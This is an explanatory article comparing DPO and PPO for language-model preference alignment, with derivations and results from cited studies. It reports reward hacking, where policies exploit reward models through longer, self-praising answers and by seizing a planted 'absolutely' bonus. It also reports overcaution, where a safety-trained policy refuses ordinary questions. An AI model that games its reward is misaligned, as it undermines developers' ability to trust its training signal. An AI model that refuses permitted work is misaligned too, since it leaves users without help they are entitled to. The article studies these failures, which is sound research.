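# DPO and PPO for preference alignment: how they compare in deployed systems and on unfamiliar inputs

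## What preference alignment is and what the comparison is about

Preference alignment is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. Developers use it to make the model's answers more helpful, safer and easier to read.

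Most published comparisons concern two methods, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm. During training, the model produces answers, a second model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. DPO, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, trains the model directly on the stored judgements, without a scoring model or newly generated answers. Both methods can start from the same data, and in theory they have the same goal. Researchers still disagree about which one produces the better model, and for which uses.

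### From imitation to comparison

After its first round of training, a language model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it gives George W. Bush's name and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

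Part of that change comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. But each example shows only one acceptable answer, and the training signal doesn't mark any answer as worse than another. Comparisons between answers supply that information, and they apply to whole answers rather than single tokens. They are also easier to produce, because telling a good answer from a bad one takes less skill than writing a good one. Lambert notes that this holds for AI models that label data as well as for people. SFT still has to come first, because the model needs to give recognisable answers before anyone can usefully compare them.

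The unit of data is the preference pair, which is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Suppose the prompt asks how to stop a cut onion from making one's eyes water. One answer recommends chilling the onion and using a sharp knife, and explains why in a sentence. The other gives two paragraphs of onion history before it mentions a knife. An annotator marks the first as chosen. The training record holds the prompt, both answers and which one was chosen, but not how strongly the annotator preferred it. Anthropic's early annotators rated the strength of their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each rating to a binary mark before training.

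A "chosen" answer is better than the alternative shown but not necessarily correct. Both onion answers, for example, could contain the same mistake. Labels can come from paid annotators, other language models or votes on public forum comments, as Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Developers can also create a pair themselves. In one of Lambert's examples, they ask a model twice for a poem about a goldfish, once with the instruction to start each sentence with the letter g and once without. They then store the poem written with the instruction as the chosen answer to the prompt that includes it.

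### The Bradley–Terry model

To train on such marks, developers need an assumption about how preferences arise. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the probability of a judge preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

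$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

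Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(*r* of the chosen answer − *r* of the rejected one). The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two, so pairs scored in the wrong order influence training most.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it yields a simple loss. The model gives each answer a single score, which forces preferences to be transitive, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason to move to game-theoretic methods. Annotators who weigh brevity, warmth and detail differently can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by majority vote, and no three scores can reproduce that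 cycle. The limit that matters more here is that stored comparisons determine the scores only for answers similar to those in the data. For other kinds of answer, many different scores fit equally well. DPO and PPO in their usual forms both rely on this model, so both have this problem.

### The objective that both methods share

Given scores, the obvious plan would be to make the highest-scoring answers as likely as possible. In practice developers add a brake:

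$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the policy, the language model in training, which gives a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy, usually the SFT model. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's answers to prompts from a set *D*. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

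β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. If the policy gives an answer ten times as often as the reference model does, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3. The penalty for that answer is 0.23 points of reward when β is 0.1, and 2.3 points when β is 1, which only a much better answer can justify. The penalty is also asymmetric. A policy that drops half of the reference model's answers, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL divergence of only about 0.7, far less than a policy that takes up answers the reference model would almost never give.

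*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since an unrestrained policy might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The first reason follows from the limits of Bradley–Terry. The learned score only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will find poor answers that score highly. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

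### Two routes

The PPO route has two stages. Developers first train a reward model on the preference pairs, typically starting from a copy of the SFT model with an output layer that returns a single number. They then have the policy answer a set of prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and use PPO to make high-scoring answers more likely, while the KL penalty limits the change. In this second stage, the policy learns from its own current answers instead of the preference pairs. Researchers call this online training, and it means that the feedback continues to apply to the policy's current answers as the policy changes. Because the prompts need no labels, developers can use far more prompts than they have preference pairs.

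DPO trains the policy in one stage. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy and its reference model define a score for every answer, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it. This score is called the implicit reward, and it lets developers apply the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the policy. Training widens the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers, giving more weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. This training is offline, meaning that it uses data collected in advance and the policy generates no answers during training. Ivison and colleagues note that DPO therefore avoids training a reward model, generating answers slowly, and using a value model, the extra network with which PPO predicts how much reward to expect. They also note that fixed data may limit how far the policy explores.

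*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) presents DPO and PPO as different ways to optimise the same objective. Any difference between the finished models therefore has to come from how each method optimises that objective, or from how well someone ran it.

### Win rates and generalisation gaps

The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer to a comparison answer, such as a summary written by a person. If the judge prefers the model's summary for 120 of 200 forum posts, the win rate is 60%. The judge is often another language model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used GPT-5-nano, shuffled the order of the two answers, and checked a sample of its verdicts on question answering against human ones. Its verdicts matched human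 ones 62–80% of the time, while people agreed with each other 69–77% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and that changing its instructions to ask about concision as well brought its verdicts closer to theirs.

Out-of-distribution inputs are of a kind the model did not see in training, such as news articles for a model that learned to summarise forum posts. Xu and colleagues also apply the term to *answers* unlike any in the preference data. Such gaps in the data's coverage can arise even on familiar prompts. The generalisation gap is the score on the training domain minus the score on the new one. If the model above wins on 90 of 200 news articles, its win rate there is 45% and its gap is 15 points.

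It is tempting to read a small gap as good generalisation. It may only mean that the model had little to lose. Karouzos and colleagues trained two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles as well:

| Model and training | Win rate on forum posts (%) | Win rate on news articles (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, base model | 41.78 | 39.14 | 2.64 |
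| OLMo-3-7B, SFT on news, then DPO on forum posts | 91.00 | 60.40 | 30.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT and PPO on forum posts | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT and DPO on forum posts | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |

The base OLMo model has almost no gap, but it is mediocre on both kinds of text. The DPO version has a gap more than ten times as large and still beats the base model by 21 points on news articles. The two Llama rows matter more for comparing PPO with DPO. PPO's gap is 47 points smaller than DPO's, but their win rates on news articles, which matter more to someone summarising news, differ by 1.6 points.

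PPO's gap is also negative partly because PPO did poorly on the forum posts it was trained on. The SFT model it started from won on 59.57% of those posts, and PPO training lowered that to 44.30%, a drop that Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to forgetting. The gap also includes any difference in difficulty between the domains. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had a gap of 29 points before any fine-tuning. Reports of a gap should therefore include the score on the new domain.

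### The claim and its two halves

People often summarise this literature as showing that PPO suits real-world deployment while DPO generalises better. The claim about generalisation comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who found that their DPO summariser transferred better from forum posts to news articles than their PPO one. They concluded only that DPO policies "can generalize similarly well", and asked for a fuller study.

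The deployment half of the comparison goes back to Xu and colleagues, who observed that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO although DPO often led the academic benchmarks. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because OpenAI released ChatGPT six months before the DPO paper appeared and its developers could not have chosen DPO. The contrast is also out of date. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred open models, lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among models with DPO as a key stage. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert judges that reinforcement learning methods hold a slight lead in controlled comparisons, while DPO remains in wide use because it is simple.

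Neither founding paper supports the whole claim, which combines half of each paper's position. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or outperformed PPO on both familiar and new inputs. Xu and colleagues reported that PPO outperformed DPO in all their experiments, and argued that DPO is more easily disrupted by answers outside its training data.

"Real-world" is the vaguer of the two terms. If it refers to cost, DPO starts with an advantage, for the reasons Ivison and colleagues give. It can also refer to control, meaning how easily developers can change what the training rewards and keep the model within set limits. Xu and colleagues put much of their emphasis on hard tasks, especially competitive programming. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) looked at answer style, among other things, and found that PPO best balanced conciseness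 and proactivity (roughly, volunteering useful help), while DPO was among the leaders on both factual accuracy and safety.

These need separate tests, since a method can win programming contests and still cost more than a small team can afford. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* uses "real-world" in another sense. It uses out-of-distribution inputs to represent real-world conditions, and tests which methods still perform well on them without careful tuning. In that sense, the method better suited to the real world would also have to be the one that generalises better, so the claim could not hold.

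## How to train a model with PPO, and how it goes wrong

OpenAI researchers designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*). They wanted to take several training steps on each batch of experience without the destructively large changes to the policy that this often causes. In preference alignment, the experience consists of the policy's own answers.

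Training can fail in two ways. The policy may get worse at earning the reward, usually because of poor settings. Or the reward may rise while the answers get worse, because the reward model scores bad answers highly. The remedies differ, so developers need to know which failure has occurred.

### The training loop

Developers train the reward model before the loop starts, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section, −log σ(*r*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*, *y*<sub>c</sub>) − *r*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*, *y*<sub>r</sub>)), averaged over the preference pairs. Here *r*<sub>φ</sub> is the score from a reward model with parameters φ, *y*<sub>c</sub> is the chosen answer and *y*<sub>r</sub> is the rejected one. Ivison and colleagues make one pass through the pairs and then keep the reward model fixed.

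The loop itself needs four models in memory:

| Model | What it is for | Does it change during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates the answers; it is the model that developers keep | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores each finished answer | No |
| Value model | Predicts, from a partial answer, how much reward is still to come | Yes |

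When a program can check the answers, as with tests for code, developers can leave out the reward model.

Each round starts with a batch of prompts (64 by default in Ivison and colleagues' setup). The policy samples an answer to each prompt, and the reward model gives each answer a single score. If an answer reaches the length limit before it ends, Ivison and colleagues replace its score with a large negative number, such as −10, to discourage unfinished answers.

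PPO treats an answer as a series of decisions, one per token, and gives each token *y*<sub>t</sub> its own reward:

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each token's reward includes its share of the KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the score. Over an answer, these rewards add up to the score minus β times the answer's log-ratio, as in the objective that PPO shares with DPO.

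PPO then needs to know whether an answer did better or worse than usual for its prompt. Some prompts are easy, and a score of 0.8 may be poor for one of those. The value model *V* supplies the baseline. The advantage of a token is the reward collected from that token onwards, minus the value model's prediction just before it:

$$A_t = G_t - V(x, y_{<t}), \qquad G_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} R_{t'}$$

Most implementations use a refinement called generalised advantage estimation, which blends the rewards collected with the value model's later predictions. A parameter λ sets the weight given to each. At λ = 1 the estimate reduces to the formula above, and lower settings rely more on the value model. Xu and colleagues used λ = 1, and Ivison and colleagues used λ = 0.95.

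The last step changes the policy. PPO maximises the clipped objective of Schulman and colleagues:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The ratio ρ<sub>t</sub> is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under π<sub>old</sub>, the policy that generated the batch. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. At the same time, a squared-error loss trains the value model to predict the returns *G*<sub>t</sub>.

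π<sub>old</sub> is easy to confuse with the reference model, and the appendix to Ivison and colleagues' paper has the reference model in this formula. The KL penalty uses the reference model to limit how far the policy drifts from its starting point over the whole run, while the clip uses π<sub>old</sub> to limit how far the policy moves on any one batch.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. With ε at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Replacing the clip with a KL penalty between successive policies gave 0.74 at best. With neither the clip nor the penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than the random policy, because one of the seven tasks had a very low score.

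### One update in numbers

Suppose the policy answers the onion question from the previous section and the reward model scores the answer at 1.2. The answer's log-ratio to the reference model is 8, so the policy is about 3,000 times as likely as the reference model to produce this exact text. Over 200 tokens, that makes each token only about 4% more likely on average.

With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which leaves a return of 0.8. The value model predicted a return of 0.5 before the first token, so that token's advantage is 0.3, and PPO makes it more likely.

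Suppose a token has an advantage of 0.3 and, after a few gradient steps on the same batch, 1.3 times its old probability. Without clipping, its term in the objective would be 1.3 × 0.3 = 0.39. Clipping the ratio to 1.2 gives 0.36, and the objective uses the smaller number. If the ratio rises further, the term stays at 0.36, so it contributes no gradient.

The clip works in one direction only. If the advantage had been −0.3, the unclipped product would be −0.39 and the clipped product −0.36, and the objective would use the smaller, unclipped one. The token's probability has risen when it should have fallen, and the unclipped gradient still pushes it back down.

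Clipping the ratio to π<sub>old</sub> matters only if developers take more than one gradient step per batch, because the ratio is exactly 1 on the first step. Xu and colleagues split each batch of 512 answers into four parts and took a step on each. Ivison and colleagues take one step per batch by default, so the ratio stays at 1 and clipping has no effect.

### When PPO makes a model worse

In 2024, Xu and colleagues added three techniques, one after another, to a plain version of PPO. They ran the experiments on dialogue data from Anthropic and on two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. The programming runs used CodeLlama-34B, which newer coding models have since surpassed. Pass@5 is the share of problems that at least one of five generated programs solves, and pass@1k is the same measure with a thousand programs.

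| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory, pass@5 (%) | APPS competition, pass@5 (%) | CodeContests, pass@1k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Plain PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving-average reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

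Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The moving-average reference model slowly follows the policy instead of staying fixed, so the KL penalty keeps the policy less close to the SFT model. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference would hold the policy back on hard tasks.

Plain PPO cut the pass rate on introductory problems to less than half of what it was before PPO. The fault lay in the optimisation rather than the reward, since the reward came from running the programs and gave 10 points for passing every test and 0 otherwise. A plausible cause is that successes were rare and carried large rewards, so a few answers in a batch of 64 could cause large, erratic changes in the policy.

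This did not show up in the dialogue results, where plain PPO achieved more than nine tenths of the full recipe's improvement. Settings that look sound on chat data can fail badly on code.

Xu and colleagues credit the large batch with the greatest benefit, but in their results advantage normalisation produced the bigger gain at every level of APPS. On introductory problems, normalisation only brought performance back to about the SFT level, and the larger batch raised it clearly above that. Each technique was added to the earlier ones, so the experiment can't show what any of them would do alone. There is some outside support for normalisation. Ivison and colleagues compared their PPO code with several other open implementations on eight design choices, and advantage normalisation was the only one that all of them had adopted.

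On much else the two teams' recipes disagree:

| Setting | Xu and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Answers per batch | 512 | 64 |
| Passes through the prompts | 5 for dialogue, 16 for code | 1 |
| KL penalty strength β | 0.1 | 0.05, or 0.0325 with a 70B reward model |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Ivison and colleagues found that making more than one pass through the prompts brought no improvement and sometimes made training collapse. Reusing each batch several times also destabilised training. Training was also unstable at first with a batch of 512 answers, one of the techniques that helped Xu and colleagues. Ivison and colleagues had the policy take eight steps on the batch using advantages from an outdated copy of the value model, which was learning too slowly to give reliable estimates. Recomputing the values before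 each step fixed the problem.

These problems weaken many comparisons between PPO and DPO, though they don't make PPO a bad method. When PPO performs worse than its own SFT model, as it did on forum posts in the experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, poor settings are one possible explanation, so it helps to check how much tuning each method got.

### What a better reward model buys

PPO learns only from scores, so a better reward model should produce a better policy. Ivison and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2. They varied the reward model's size (13 or 70 billion parameters) and its training data, which was either UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4, or a mix of about 260,000 pairs from six sources.

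| Reward model | RewardBench score | Grade-school maths after PPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate after PPO (%) | Average over all tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

RewardBench measures how often a reward model ranks known better answers above worse ones. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, by six points, produced the worst of the four policies. The larger reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the mathematics score by five points, where the SFT model had scored 46.0%, but raised the average score by only 0.6 points. The only other clear gain was on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test judged by a language model, and it came with a lower average score.

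The larger reward models helped more when the training prompts matched the test. With prompts from the training set of the same maths benchmark, the best policy reached 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's own, perhaps because its scores were unreliable on unfamiliar questions. Broadening the prompts can also reduce performance. In a run on Llama 3 8B with the 70B reward model, adding maths and coding prompts cut the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6, below the SFT model's 58.6.

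Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found a much larger effect in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, a relative of PPO described below, and swapped reward models. The SFT model averaged 7.1 on three chat benchmarks. Training raised that to 8.8 with a weaker reward model, ArmoRM, and to 33.1 with a stronger one, Skywork-V2. Much of the difference from the 2024 result probably comes from the choice of tests, because reward models are trained mostly on judgements about chat. Bhaskar and colleagues tested mainly chat, while Ivison and colleagues averaged over factual knowledge, coding and safety as well. Even with the stronger reward model, the score on a general-knowledge test fell from 61.1 to 47.7 in the version that reasons before it answers.

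### Reward over-optimisation

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of answers, and human labels at that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then ran PPO against the smaller models with no KL penalty, which let them track the gold model's scores throughout training.

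The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. The curve fits a simple formula in *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here *a* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *b* sets how soon the gains run out. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d*\* = e<sup>*a*/*b* − 1</sup>, where the gain in gold score is *b* times *d*\*. The policy falls back to its starting gold score at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

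Larger reward models lowered *b*, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger KL divergence. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but making four passes over the same ones didn't help. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but it peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

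Gao and colleagues also found that, at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the settings. It fits a test by Xu and colleagues, who kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. Removing the penalty lowered their dialogue reward only from 0.718 to 0.705, while doubling its coefficient to 0.2 cut the reward to 0.629. Ivison and colleagues instead trained for a fixed single pass, and with a 13B reward model they saw large drops in performance when the penalty coefficient β was too small. With their 70B reward model, the penalty could be weaker.

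The gold model's judgments are always consistent, unlike people's, and it shares its architecture with the models that learn from it, so the exact curve may not carry over to human preferences. The curve also doesn't settle how far developers should let the policy move for a given number of comparisons, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines. Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, even though it does without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO-type methods.

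Without a gold model, developers have to rely on warning signs, the clearest of which is that scores on some tests rise while others fall. When Ivison and colleagues extended their best run to three passes, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving. But scores on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a minimum length, peaked halfway through the first pass, and mathematics scores peaked at the end of it. The reward model had learned from GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval, so a developer watching only that test would have kept training. Bhaskar and colleagues saw IFEval fall from 50.5 to 42.0 under PPO while chat scores rose. They suggest that a reward model trained on preferences is poor at detecting whether an answer obeys an instruction such as "do not use commas".

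Changes in style can also reveal the problem. In one of Bhaskar and colleagues' GRPO runs, answers grew by an average of 166 words and nearly seven bullet points. More of them included self-praise ("comprehensive") or ended with an offer to say more. To test how quickly a policy learns to exploit a loophole, the team added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward of any answer containing "absolutely". Within 100 training steps, the share of such answers rose from 3% to 95%.

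Gaps in the preference data can have the same effect. Xu and colleagues trained a PPO model on a safety dataset after removing every pair whose two answers were both safe or both unsafe. The remaining pairs taught the reward model only about safety. Refusing is always safe, and the policy often declined to answer. Its responses were still safe 94.9% of the time, but its helpfulness score dropped from 1.69 to −8.04.

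The usual remedies follow from these results. Developers can tune β or stop training early, choosing the checkpoint with tests that don't involve the reward model. They can also use a larger reward model or train it on more comparisons, which will let them optimise the policy further before quality falls. Where a program can check the answer, it can replace the learned reward, although this does not fix the optimisation failures described in the previous section.

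### GRPO and the case for a value model

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the value model. For each prompt the policy generates a group of *K* answers, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. In the form that Bhaskar and colleagues give, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j$$

The common version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The rest is PPO's clipped objective, with an optional KL penalty. If four answers to the onion question score 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the advantages before that division are 0.7, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whereas a value model can in principle assign higher advantages to a good opening than to a bad ending. If all the answers in a group get the same score, as happens when a problem is too hard for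 the policy, their advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

GRPO became popular with the reasoning models of 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1 to work through problems at length before answering. It suits that work because a program marks each answer right or wrong, which makes scores within a group directly comparable. GRPO also doesn't need a value network, so developers have one fewer large network to store and keep stable. That network can cause a PPO run to fail, as Ivison and colleagues' trouble with outdated value estimates showed.

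Bhaskar and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO with a learned reward model, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In seven of the eight pairs of runs that began with SFT, GRPO had the higher average across seven benchmarks, by up to 4 points. It also scored lower than PPO on IFEval in seven of the eight pairs, so some of its lead may reflect harder optimisation of what the reward model favours. The gap was widest when they skipped SFT on Qwen2.5-7B, where GRPO raised the average from 11.9 to 33.5 and PPO lowered it to 8.3. The team did not tune its settings extensively, so PPO may again have failed for lack of tuning. GRPO worked without extensive tuning, which still counts in its favour.

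The best recent evidence for keeping a value model comes from training on unreliable rewards. In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on customer-service dialogues, using a reward model that made frequent errors. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across five dialogue domains was 86.26% before reinforcement learning, 85.20% after PPO and 28.75% after GRPO. GRPO computes its baseline from a small group of responses, so wrong scores make it noisy, whereas PPO's value model averages over everything it was trained on.

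The value model may not be the only source of protection, however. REINFORCE++ also has no value model, but it normalises advantages across the whole batch, and it held at 83.85%. Batch-wide normalisation may therefore offer much of the same protection with less computation. Zhu and colleagues' own method, DVPO, did best at 86.79%, barely above the starting point. Its value model predicts a range of possible outcomes instead of a single number.

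The advantage is less clear outside dialogue. The same team trained on science questions, using the majority vote among the model's own answers as labels, some of which were wrong. On science and mathematics tests together, PPO averaged 37.34% and GRPO 35.77%. When the team trained on mathematics instead, GRPO scored higher, at 35.28% to PPO's 34.72%. The starting model scored 34.64%.

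## How to train a model with DPO, and how it goes wrong

DPO trains the policy on stored pairs of answers by gradient descent, much as SFT trains it on example answers. This removes most of the settings that can make PPO unstable. But the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers in a pair, which causes several of DPO's failures.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that DPO shares with PPO. For one prompt *x* and a given set of scores *r*, it is a sum over every possible answer:

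$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big]$$

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and divides by a constant so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

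Substituting this into the sum turns the objective into β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals π\*, so that policy maximizes the objective. With β at 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities under π\* is e² ≈ 7.4 times the ratio under the reference model.

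This formula gives the best policy, but nobody can use it directly, because *Z*(*x*) runs over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>1000</sup> possible answers of 200 tokens. DPO avoids the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same β log *Z*(*x*), so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, in place of π\* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

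$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_c - \ell_r)\big), \qquad \ell_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here ℓ<sub>c</sub> and ℓ<sub>r</sub> are the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected answer, and the logarithms are natural ones.

Dropping *Z*(*x*) does not make the method less general. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every such family of rewards includes one that a policy can express as a log-ratio.

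DPO computes the loss for each pair from four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model. The reference model and the answers never change, so developers can compute the reference model's two log-probabilities once, before training starts.

### What a training step does

Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It scales both changes by β and by a weight equal to the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected answer beats the chosen one. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model could degenerate.

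The table follows one pair with β at 0.1.

| State of the policy | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | β × gap | Loss | Chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 |
| Policy A | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 7.4 |
| Policy B | −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.018 |

Policy A has learned what the developers wanted, while Policy B is about 2% as likely as the reference model to give the chosen answer. The gap between the log-ratios is 5 for both policies, so they have the same loss and the same weight, 0.38.

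Training can arrive at B even though every step pushes the chosen answer's probability up, because the two answers share the model's parameters and often much of their wording. Pushing the rejected answer's probability down can therefore lower the chosen answer's too, by more than the upward push raises it.

### When chosen answers become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Probabilities add up to 1, so when both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers gain it. The effect is benign if those other answers are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they mean the opposite.

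The team first tested the problem with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that became notably more likely were other spellings of it, such as lowercase "yes".

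The model's geometry explains the difference. A language model scores each possible next word by comparing an internal vector with a vector for that word. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector along the difference between the two words' vectors. What the words share, including their negative meaning, largely cancels out of that difference, and what remains may point towards "Yes".

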